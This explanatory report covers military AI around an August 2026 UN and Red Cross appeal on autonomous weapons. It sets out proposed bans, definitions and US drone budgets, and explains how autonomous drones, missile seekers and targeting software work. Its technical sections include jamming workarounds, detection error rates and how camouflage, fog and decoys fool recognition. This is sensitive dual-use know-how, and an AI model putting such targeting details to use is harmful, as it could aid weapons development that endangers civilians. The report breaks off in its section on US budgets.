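# Military AI investment by the United States, China, Ukraine and India at the time of the August 2026 UN warning on autonomous weapons

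## What did the UN warn of in August 2026, and which countries were said to be investing?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. The same ability is now spreading to cheap drones, and governments disagree about how much of the decision to use force they may leave to a machine. They have discussed this in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, but have not yet agreed on binding rules.

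On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that the world was close to letting machines target people, and asked governments to negotiate a treaty. The same month, the Indian broadcaster WION reported that the United States, China, Ukraine and India were investing heavily in autonomous drones, smart missiles, battlefield surveillance and target identification. Guterres and Spoljaric were warning about one class of weapon, and much of what WION listed falls outside it.

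### The appeal of 25 August

Alessandra Vellucci, director of the UN Information Service, read the appeal aloud at a UN Geneva press briefing. "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," Guterres and Spoljaric had written, by which they meant "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told the briefing that there was no confirmed evidence that this had happened. However, Louis (2026) noted in *UN, Red Cross heads warn autonomous weapons poised to cross* that The New York Times had just reported that an AI-guided drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

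The two leaders argued mainly that the law had fallen further behind weapons technology, which had advanced at record speed since their first appeal in 2023. They added that engineers who build these systems had themselves raised the alarm. UNOG Newsroom's *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on autonomous weapons* reported that Mélanie Régimbal, who runs the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, said autonomous functions are getting cheaper and easier to fit to existing weapons, and that states should draw boundaries before harmful practices become hard to reverse.

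Gisel worried about what could change between launch and impact. A soldier may surrender or be wounded, and the law then protects him from attack. Civilians may enter the area, or a situation may arise that nobody planned for. A person watching the target may notice the change and call off the attack, but an autonomous weapon has only its sensors and the instructions it was given before launch.

Guterres and Spoljaric wanted negotiations on a legally binding instrument to begin at once, and they called the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November the "clearest path available". Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that the conference ended without opening treaty negotiations.

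### Two bans, and limits on everything else

In August, the two leaders asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without listing them. The details came from Gisel's answers to journalists and from earlier ICRC texts. Gisel stressed that the ICRC was not seeking to prohibit all autonomous weapons. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reports that he considered a ban essential for two categories: weapons whose effects the operators cannot adequately predict, and weapons that directly target human beings.

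The proposal on unpredictable weapons goes back to October 2023, when the ICRC published the *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*. Guterres and Spoljaric asked states then to conclude a treaty by 2026, so the August statement was in part an admission that the deadline was about to pass. Their example of an unpredictable weapon was one controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description is loose, because developers generally train a drone's image-recognition software beforehand and then freeze it. The software does not rewrite itself in flight, though it can still misread a scene unlike those in its training data. A treaty that followed the example literally would have outlawed almost any weapon that uses AI to recognise its targets. The 2026 appeal no longer contains the example,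 and Gisel's test is narrower because it depends on whether the people using the weapon can foresee what its force will do.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the same month, put the ban on targeting people in treaty language. The proposed text would prohibit the development and use of any autonomous weapon that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the stored pattern, such as a shape or a heat signature, that the weapon compares with what its sensors pick up. The wording about triggers closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines, which makes sense because a landmine also attacks whoever triggers it.

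The ICRC gave several reasons for taking such a strong position. It found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of unlawfully killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expected the weapons to spread to police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might get hold of them too.

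Even so, the ban would not cover many autonomous weapons. It would still allow a drone to find and destroy tanks without human approval, even with crews inside, because the drone's target profile describes the vehicle rather than the people in it. Much of the work on autonomous attack drones focuses on vehicles, radars, ships and other drones as targets, and the ICRC wants restrictions on weapons that attack them.

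Under the restrictions proposed in the 2023 appeal, states would limit the types of target, where, when and for how long a weapon operates, and the scale of force. People would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time. These limits support each other. An operator who releases a weapon over a small area for ten minutes can have a fair idea of what is there, but becomes less certain as the area or duration increases.

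By 2026 the ICRC was more specific about targets, and proposed restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Unlike a warship, the bus then stops being a lawful target, but a weapon that has it on its list may still strike it.

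By the time of the appeal, only some of the proposals were in the draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, where states had worked on a text since 2024. The draft prohibited using weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires. It did not ban targeting people, and it no longer included the limit to military objectives by nature that earlier versions had contained. The ICRC asked for both provisions but still judged the draft good enough to start negotiations on.

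### What makes a weapon autonomous

At the August briefing, Gisel defined autonomous weapons in the usual way, as weapons that "select and engage targets without further human interventions" once someone has activated them. Such weapons need not be new or use AI. Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun that the US Navy developed and more than twenty other states later adopted. Guns of this type have been in service since the early 1980s. Gisel also mentioned ship defences, and said that autonomous weapons of this older sort had caused casualties among combatants.

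A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, though it may fly or home in by itself. For example, if a drone pilot marks a truck on her screen and the drone steers itself through the last few hundred metres after jamming has cut the radio link, the drone is semi-autonomous because she chose the truck. If she instead sends it to a stretch of road with instructions to hit any military truck it finds, it is autonomous. The airframe, camera and explosive may be identical in both cases, so a photograph will seldom show which kind of weapon it is. Some weapons also allow either mode, which Gisel said complicates the matter.

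The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf as semi-autonomous. It gave anti-missile systems on warships as an example of fully autonomous weapons already in use.

States have no legally binding definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), only a description negotiated by the expert group, and its wording shows where they found the boundary difficult to draw. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, covered a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Such a weapon still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target. Otherwise, a government could have argued that its weapon fell outside the category because a person wrote the target list.

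In September 2026, shortly before the text went to adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put two further understandings on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first was that a weapon falls under the description if it is capable of choosing and attacking targets alone, whatever its designers' purpose or its main function. The second was that, in an attack on several targets, the weapon is selecting targets if the planners have named only a class, such as armoured vehicles, and left it to determine which ones to attack, but not if they have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves.

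The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as in den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. News agencies presented this as a breakthrough on the definition, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) counted 128 countries behind it. The agreement has little legal weight. In den Bosch himself called the key paragraph a "working characterization", and the group's mandate was to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so those elements might end up in a treaty or a political declaration. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated that the text created no new legal obligations. Governments can still use their own definitions at home.

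### Software that recommends

Some of the most widely used military AI is decision-support software, which sorts sensor and intelligence data and proposes targets or actions to a commander. The best-known American case is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, the system puts incoming data on one live map, and machine-learning models classify the objects they detect and give each a confidence score. Maven does not fire weapons. A person decides whether to attack and which weapon to use, and that weapon may contain no AI.

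Software of this kind therefore falls outside the expert group's description, which requires a system that engages its target. But it is still part of the debate over human control. Campaigners and many governments use that term to mean that people, not machines, should decide on the use of force, though there is disagreement about what meets that demand. An officer who accepts a long list of machine-made suggestions in a few minutes has formally decided on every strike, but may have exercised little judgment.

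### WION's four countries

The list of the United States, China, Ukraine and India comes from WION, not the UN. Guterres and Spoljaric named no country in their appeal, and Régimbal told reporters that the risks were global and did not come only from the most technologically advanced armies.

Other sources list different countries. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told UN Geneva (2025) that the United States was driving the development of autonomous weapons and that Russia, China, Israel and South Korea had also invested heavily. *Understanding Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems or LAWS* (2025), an article in the Indian magazine The Week, named Britain, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Türkiye as reported investors alongside the United States. Both lists include Russia, but neither includes Ukraine or India. Russia's absence is the strangest thing about WION's list of four, given that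 Russia is fighting one of the largest drone wars in history.

The lists differ partly because they cover different things. Wareham and The Week were concerned with autonomous weapons, while WION's four headings are broader. An "autonomous" drone may or may not choose its own targets, a smart missile usually homes in on a target that someone has given it, and surveillance and target identification are mostly done by decision-support software. A country could spend large sums under all four headings without owning any of the weapons that Guterres and Spoljaric want to prohibit. So even if WION is right about the spending, it is unclear how much of it relates to the weapons they warned about.

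### Four things that "investment" can mean

Reports on military technology use the word for money, and sometimes hardware, at quite different stages:

- A budget request is the sum that a defence ministry or a president asks for. The legislature can cut it or refuse it.
- Approved money is what the ministry has permission to spend. It may spend the money late, or not at all.
- A signed contract commits the buyer to a supplier. Announcements often give the ceiling, the most that the buyer could order over several years, and the first firm order may be a small part of that.
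- A weapon in service is one that troops hold, have trained with and may use. Prototypes, trials and parade exhibits do not qualify.

A ministry might ask for $1 billion for drones, receive $600 million the next year and sign a contract for $400 million the year after that. A journalist could truthfully report any of the three figures as the country's investment in drones. Adding them up would give $2 billion, five times the value of the contract.

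*Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article on the spread of military drones, reports that an American plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones had fallen short. The plan had funding but produced too few drones. The article also reports that China showed AI-powered drones at its September military parade, though a parade doesn't show how many the army owns or whether they work as advertised. It also quotes President Vladimir Putin's figure of 1.5 million drones produced in Russia in a year. A count of finished drones is more informative than a budget figure, but this one covers drones in general, so it doesn't measure autonomy.

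How well outsiders can see each stage varies by country. The Pentagon publishes its budget requests in great detail, and Congress debates them in public. China releases little beyond a yearly total for defence, so analysts studying it rely on procurement notices, company announcements and what the army chooses to display.

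## How do AI-enabled drones, missiles and targeting systems work?

The four technologies WION lists (autonomous drones, smart missiles, battlefield surveillance and target identification) share one basic operation. Software compares what a sensor picks up with stored examples or descriptions of a target and scores how well they match. After a match, a surveillance system may only put a dot on an officer's map, while a drone or missile may fly into the object.

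### A drone attack from launch to impact

The standard small attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people for a single strike, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software can take over parts of this work one at a time.

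| Stage | A person may | Software may |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | fly the drone by video, or plot its route | follow the route and work out the drone's position |
| Search | choose the area and watch the video | scan every frame for possible targets |
| Recognition | judge what an object is | label the object and give a confidence score |
| Choice of target | pick the object to attack | pick an object that fits a stored profile |
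| Lock | mark the object on the screen | follow the object as it moves |
| Strike | steer in, or call off the attack | steer in without help |

An autopilot normally finds its position by satellite. Jammers can drown out the satellite signals, so some drones instead compare the view from their camera with stored pictures of the ground. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) reported that Russia's Geran drones can now do this. Ukraine's long-range drones use a similar method, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. A typical route has more than 1,000 waypoints, to avoid air defences. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) traces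 the technique to technology that American industry pioneered decades ago. If planners have already given a drone the position of its target, such as a refinery, it can navigate like this for hundreds of kilometres without choosing anything to attack.

Recognition software detects parts of the image that may contain something of interest, gives each one a label such as "tank" or "truck", and then follows the object from frame to frame. Modern versions use neural networks, which developers train on labelled pictures until the software reliably links certain combinations of edges, shapes and textures to a label. The network draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. The developer or the army sets a threshold, and the software ignores anything that scores below it.

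CSIS found that Ukrainian software could recognise targets from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. One Ukrainian kit distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. But these labels only describe what an object looks like, and the camera image may not show whether a minivan is carrying soldiers or a family.

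Autonomous weapons differ from semi-autonomous ones in whether a person chooses the target. A person chooses it for the LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones. According to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, the operator confirms the target by eye, usually from up to 2 kilometres away, and presses a button, after which the interceptor flies in by itself. Other drones allow either arrangement. The Bumblebee, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can work with or without a pilot, as LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reported. Its software helps it pick out one target from a database, lock on and fly to impact.

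People and software can also share the choice of target, as in the Russian strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Experts in a New York Times report carried by The San Juan Daily Star said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The Insider reported that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) explained that investigators concluded no pilot was involved partly because the drone had a camera but no antenna for an operator's link. Although people had picked the gas station, the drone was autonomous under the usual definition because software selected the object to hit.

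Small Wars Journal (2026) makes the same distinction in discussing a reported Ukrainian trial, the "Terminator" test. In current American practice, AI may help to detect, identify or prioritise targets, but a human makes the final decision to attack. If the reports are accurate, the Ukrainian test left that decision to the machine.

Locking on is a simpler task for the software. In a demonstration that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck on the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. This kind of tracking works on almost anything with a clear outline, whether a tank or an ambulance, so attacking the right target depends on the pilot's judgement when she flips the switch.

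The pilot may still be able to influence the drone during its final dive. Operators of the LITAVR can control its thrust and detonate it remotely. Users of VGI-9, another Ukrainian targeting system, can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank. These controls need a working radio link, so nobody can call off the attack if jamming cuts the link after the drone locks on to its target.

### Why jamming pushes decisions onto the drone

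A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use. CSIS reported that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. The pilot most needs the video within that radius. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about eleven seconds to cross 300 metres, and without a pilot or terminal guidance it will probably miss.

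With terminal guidance, the pilot locks onto a target from outside the jammed area and software flies the drone the rest of the way. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quoted a Ukrainian pilot on a strike 20 kilometres away against what appeared to be a tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." The software also helps where there is no jammer. Hills and buildings can block the signal as a drone descends, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, enough time for a truck at 60 kilometres an hour to move 33 to 50 metres. Ukrainian users say automated guidance gives them several times as many hits.

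Long-range jamming is harder to get around. If the link fails before the drone reaches the search area, the pilot cannot see a target to mark. Planners can choose a fixed target such as a bridge before launch, but a moving truck will be somewhere else by the time the drone arrives, so software has to find it. Software has to do more of the tasks in the table the earlier jamming cuts the link.

The standard version of Russia's Molniya drone is a simple plywood aircraft with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. It normally needs an operator and a radio link, which Ukraine can jam or use to detect the drone. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that the AI version needs neither an operator nor a radio link, so Ukraine has to shoot it down.

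Autonomy is only one way to deal with jamming. Russia also flies drones that unwind a long optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, and jammers cannot affect it. A person can therefore control the drone until impact, but the length of the fibre limits its range.

In June 2026, most drones in Ukraine were still between manual flight and full autonomy. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported that pilots flew them by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch of the flight. According to the article, full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military.

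UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, a UN summary of military uses of AI, warns that guiding a drone's final approach under interference shifts critical judgements away from operators. The size of that shift depends on how far the drone is from the target when the pilot locks on. She judges the target before then, but if the link fails afterwards, she can no longer change her mind. At the speed above, the remaining flight takes eleven seconds from 300 metres and more than a minute from 2 kilometres. Better recognition at long range therefore makes the drone harder to stop with a jammer, but leaves more time for the situation around the target to change.

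### How one operator can direct a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate. Suppose an operator orders twelve drones to search a wood. Software divides the wood into strips and sends a drone to each. The drones share their positions and what they detect, and if one crashes, the others cover its strip. When two drones find the same vehicle, the software uses their positions to identify it as one vehicle and assigns only one of them to it. The operator gives orders to the group and does not need to fly any of the drones.

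A drone swarm is semi-autonomous if its operator marks five vehicles for attack and the software only decides which drone attacks which vehicle. It is autonomous if the operator orders it to destroy any armoured vehicles in a wood. Watching twelve video feeds at once is impractical, so the operator is strongly tempted to give the broader order.

Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, rather than each following its own pilot or fixed route. When CSIS examined Ukraine's drones, swarming was still limited to small experiments, and nobody had yet developed drones that fully communicated, made decisions and adapted together. Jamming can also disrupt a swarm by interrupting the messages between its drones.

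Battlefield management software can save armies some staff even without a swarm. Ukraine's Delta, for example, shows whose drone is where, and according to CSIS, such software can also assign tasks and keep aircraft apart. It can direct drones of very different types because the coordination happens in the command software instead of on board. The ICRC (2026) lists swarms among the developments that risk eroding existing legal limits, along with AI in targeting and looser constraints on where and against what armies use autonomous weapons.

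### Missiles that search for a stored target type

Many smart missiles fly to coordinates or follow a target that a person has already picked. Others have to search for their target at the end of their flight. For example, a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to reach a warship 150 kilometres away, and a ship travelling at 30 knots can move more than 9 kilometres in that time. The missile then has to find the ship again and avoid hitting another vessel, such as a ferry.

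The missile does this with a seeker, a sensor in its nose that may be an infrared camera or a radar. Software separates a warm or reflective object from the background and measures features such as its length, its outline and the position of its brightest points. It compares these measurements with the stored target profile, and if they are close enough, the missile steers towards the object.

Weapons that attack radars can use a simpler method than image recognition. A radar has to transmit to work, so the weapon can detect the right kind of signal and fly towards its source. Some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, use this method.

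Identifying targets is harder for seekers that rely on images. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, explains that very small targets have little shape or texture for software to recognize. Cloud edges, reflections from the sea and deliberate interference all produce false matches. Radar can work at night and through cloud, but its images look unlike photographs. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) covers synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along a flight path into one detailed image. The same vehicle can look different in these images when it turns or its parts move, and speckle, a grainy pattern, can hide details.

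The title of that survey also indicates how old the idea is. Engineers could write rules by hand for finding a ship on open water or a radar with a known signal, because these targets stand out and little else resembles them. Machine learning made it practical to look for more varied targets against messier backgrounds, such as vehicles among trees or houses. The ICRC observes that militaries have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, often with a person supervising. The older software was cruder, but its mistakes were less likely to be dangerous in those places.

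### Surveillance software that ranks targets for a person

Surveillance produces far more material than people can watch or read. A decision-support system first collects it in one place. Ukraine's Delta takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, acoustic sensor readings and reports that civilians send through chatbots, according to CSIS.

The software then fuses the reports by working out which of them concern the same thing. Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher, a microphone picks up a launch three minutes later, and a resident reports smoke from the next field. There may be one launcher or three. The software compares the places, times and types of object, then merges the reports into a single entry or keeps them apart. Ukraine's ePPO app does something similar for air defence. Civilians choose "drone", "missile", "aircraft" or "helicopter" and press a button, and software estimates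 the flight path. CSIS reported that the data appears on the air-defence map within two to seven seconds.

The software then ranks the targets. It may weigh how dangerous each one is, how close it is to friendly troops and how much it matters to the mission. The ranked list includes pictures, locations and perhaps a suggested weapon for each target. An officer can approve an entry, reject it or send a drone for another look. The American Maven system works broadly this way. Khachatryan, who cites the Israeli tools Gospel and Lavender, writes that targeting algorithms have cut decision times from days to minutes, and sometimes to seconds.

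People set the criteria for ranking targets, but the software's ranking then affects which targets an officer sees. Officers may never look at a target ranked fortieth, and they may accept the top entries too readily. The risk is greater where a system identifies individuals, and UNRIC warns that some databases link people to armed groups using data that may be biased or incomplete.

If the software sent drones to attack the top entries without human approval, it would no longer be decision support. CSIS argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon, even though it runs on a server and carries no explosive.

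Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let military systems work with text and answer questions in ordinary words. This is useful because much intelligence arrives as text or speech. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, uses AI to transcribe intercepted calls, sort through group chats and extract places, names and sightings of equipment. Its founder told CSIS that, by the company's own estimate, it needs about 99 percent less human labour than doing this by hand.

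Models that accept images as well as text can also help analysts identify what they see. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes an assistant that runs without an internet connection and answers questions from a Brazilian Air Force manual on electronic targets. An analyst looking at a radar in a satellite image might ask which type has an antenna of that shape. The assistant searches the manual for relevant passages, writes an answer and cites them. Language models can produce fluent but wrong answers, and the citations let the analyst check a passage in a minute or so. But an analyst who has misread the image may still identify the wrong radar, because the citations only show what the manual contains.

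### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector can find nearly every target even if most of the objects it flags are not targets. In a hypothetical example, a surveillance system detects 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. Its software flags 95% of the targets and 5% of the other objects, which amounts to 19 targets and 49 false alarms.

It therefore finds 19 of the 20 targets. The other 980 objects are civilian trucks, tractors, wrecks and so on, and 5% of 980 is 49. The officer receives 68 alerts, of which 19 are right, or 28%. The result changes a lot with the number of real targets:

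| Objects detected | Real targets | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 19 | 499 | 4% |

The software is equally good in every row, but in the last row the army has searched a larger area, with the same 20 targets among ten times as many objects. The share of alerts that are correct is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *h* is the share of targets that the software finds and *f* is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. When targets are rare, false alerts make up most of the denominator, so most alerts are wrong.

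The army could raise the confidence threshold. Suppose the software flags only 1% of the other objects but finds 80% of the targets. In the original example, that gives 16 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 62% of the alerts are correct. However, the system misses four targets instead of one.

Adding a second sensor might work better. If an infrared camera checked all 68 alerts with the same error rates, about 18 correct alerts and two or three false ones would remain, so 88% would be correct. But this only works if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. A civilian truck with a warm engine, for example, may look like a military truck on both.

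False alerts from decision-support software mostly waste time, provided that someone checks them. Nobody checks an autonomous drone's alerts before it attacks, so in the original example, a drone that attacked the first object it flagged would have roughly a 72% chance of hitting the wrong thing.

### Tests under camouflage, bad weather and with decoys

Researchers usually score recognition by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rises when the software finds objects, labels them correctly and draws the box in the right place, and it falls when the software gives false alerts. So a score of 57 does not mean that the software found 57% of the targets.

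Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on similar photographs but only 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Branches and leaves lowered the score most, to 54.1, followed by netting, to 60.4, because both break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves most of the shape visible, lowered it only to 75.4. That score probably overstates the software's ability, since such camouflage is also meant to hide vehicles from sensors other than ordinary cameras.

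Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. The set included both the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, and a drone that confuses them could attack its own side.

The researchers then used an image-editing model to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the overall score to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so nearly half of the improvement came from training on partly hidden vehicles, however crudely they were hidden.

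Another 2026 test produced much lower scores. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of ready-made detectors on footage from military sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify the type of vehicle. The best overall score was 29.3. For small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure. These objects were at most 32 by 32 pixels, the size a distant vehicle may appear to be in drone footage.

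None of those detectors had trained on military images, so the scores are weak evidence about the software that armies actually use. Some of the errors were also harmless, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. The test is still relevant to cheap drones, because CSIS found that Ukrainian developers often start from existing open-source models. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial footage from 17.5 to 27.1.

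Fog can impair detection more than rain. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), an older detector scored 92.3 on an ordinary vehicle at noon and 94.0 in rain, but 79.0 in fog. Fog is common in Ukraine in winter, and Trench Art reports that it can blind an FPV drone until the drone is within about 15 metres of a target, though drones with AI-assisted targeting need less help. Motion blur can also be a problem. *COD10K-C* (2026), a test of software that outlines camouflaged objects, reports that one model's score could fall from 0.73 on clean images to 0.55 with moderate motion blur. The test was not specifically military, but a drone's camera often shakes or moves quickly.

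Unlike camouflage, which hides real targets, decoys add false alerts. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and dummy artillery. CSIS lists decoys among the main obstacles to target recognition but also credits AI with spotting some that people miss, and it gives no error rates for either claim. In the invented example, if 20 of the 980 other objects were decoys that the software flagged as often as real targets, false alerts would rise from 49 to 67, and only 22% of alerts would be right. Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new battlefield images to counter decoys, and the other side can respond by changing them.

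## How much is the United States spending on autonomous weapons, and on what?

The United States publishes no total for its spending on autonomous weapons. The largest figure cited is $54.6 billion, the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests and buys uncrewed and autonomous systems. The DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but by 8 December Congress had not approved the increase, and Republicans had not passed the special bill meant to fund almost all of it.

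### From $225.9 million to $54.6 billion

For fiscal 2026, Pentagon officials asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, told reporters that their next request, made in April 2026, contained $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". Another $21 billion was for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed wingmen. The total, about $75 billion, was four and a half times the previous year's request and 5% of the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted for defence.

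The comparison is rough because the budget headings changed. The $53.6 billion covers contested logistics, which means getting supplies to troops under attack, so it could pay for cargo drones. The $21 billion includes various munitions. Some counter-drone weapons select their own targets, but those targets are machines, and Guterres and Spoljaric were mainly worried about weapons that target people.

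Most of the $75 billion was for the DAWG. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* divides the DAWG money into $1 billion from the ordinary budget and $53.6 billion from reconciliation. Hurst gave the same $53.6 billion figure for autonomy, drones and logistics, so the two figures probably refer to the same money.

Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes. Both houses must first agree on a budget resolution, which sets the amounts. Republicans controlled both houses in 2026, so they could use reconciliation to fund the military without Democratic votes. They had done so in July 2025 to provide about $157 billion for defence, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*.

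Hurst gave three practical reasons for paying for the DAWG this way: the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to spend the money, it wanted a one-time boost, and the technology was changing quickly. The White House budget office also had a political reason. It wanted to separate "funding for Republican priorities from Democrat waste". A deal with Democrats on the ordinary budget would probably have meant more money for civilian programmes too.

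The increase is also smaller than it looks because the money was meant to last several years. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the Pentagon planned to spend the DAWG's $53.6 billion of reconciliation money over five years. Spread evenly, that is $10.7 billion a year, so with the $1 billion of ordinary money the office would have had about $11.7 billion in the first year. That is roughly 50 times what it received for fiscal 2026, compared with 240 times if all the money is counted in one year. Harrison thought that Congress could give the office $10 billion for 2027 and "not really change their plan at all".

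It is hard to tell what the DAWG would have bought. CSIS found little in the public budget documents about the activities this kind of money would support, which gives the Defense Secretary's office a lot of freedom and makes it difficult for Congress to check the spending. The published request did not include enough detail to work out how much would go to weapons that choose their own targets and how much to surveillance drones, control software or transport.

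### Where the money stood in August 2026

Congress writes two main defence bills a year. The authorisation bill sets policy and recommends amounts, and the appropriations bill supplies most of the money. Each bill goes through one committee in the House and one in the Senate. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* reports that three of the four committees had finished their versions by August, and that none had dealt with the $350 billion the administration wanted through reconciliation. The DAWG was first on the article's list of programmes that stood to lose the most.

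The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) contains $1 billion for the DAWG, the full amount the Pentagon requested in the ordinary budget. The committee left the other 98% of the Pentagon's request for the office to a bill that did not yet exist.

In July the House passed a budget resolution that would have allowed such a bill, but with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion. The Senate put off its vote until after the August recess. Some senators did not want a fight over it just before an election, and others thought $60 billion was too little. The DAWG's request alone would have used up nearly all of the $60 billion, but Defense One reported that most of the money would have gone to priorities connected with the war against Iran, particularly replacing munitions.

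The office also had few natural defenders in Congress. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that programmes like the DAWG's "don't employ a lot of people who vote", unlike established production lines. If reconciliation failed, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was prepared to cut some of the most expensive conventional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. Those expensive weapons are often made in factories spread across many members' districts.

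When Guterres and Spoljaric made their appeal on 25 August, the DAWG had $225.9 million for the current year and a fair chance of getting $1 billion for the next.

### Stopgap funding and the midterm elections

Congress had not passed a defence appropriations act when fiscal 2027 began, so a stopgap law is funding departments at roughly the previous year's level until 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon cannot start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception, as the House text does for submarines. A stopgap also does not renew programmes that the 2025 reconciliation law paid for. At its fiscal 2026 rate, the DAWG would have at most about $105 million for the period from October to 19 March.

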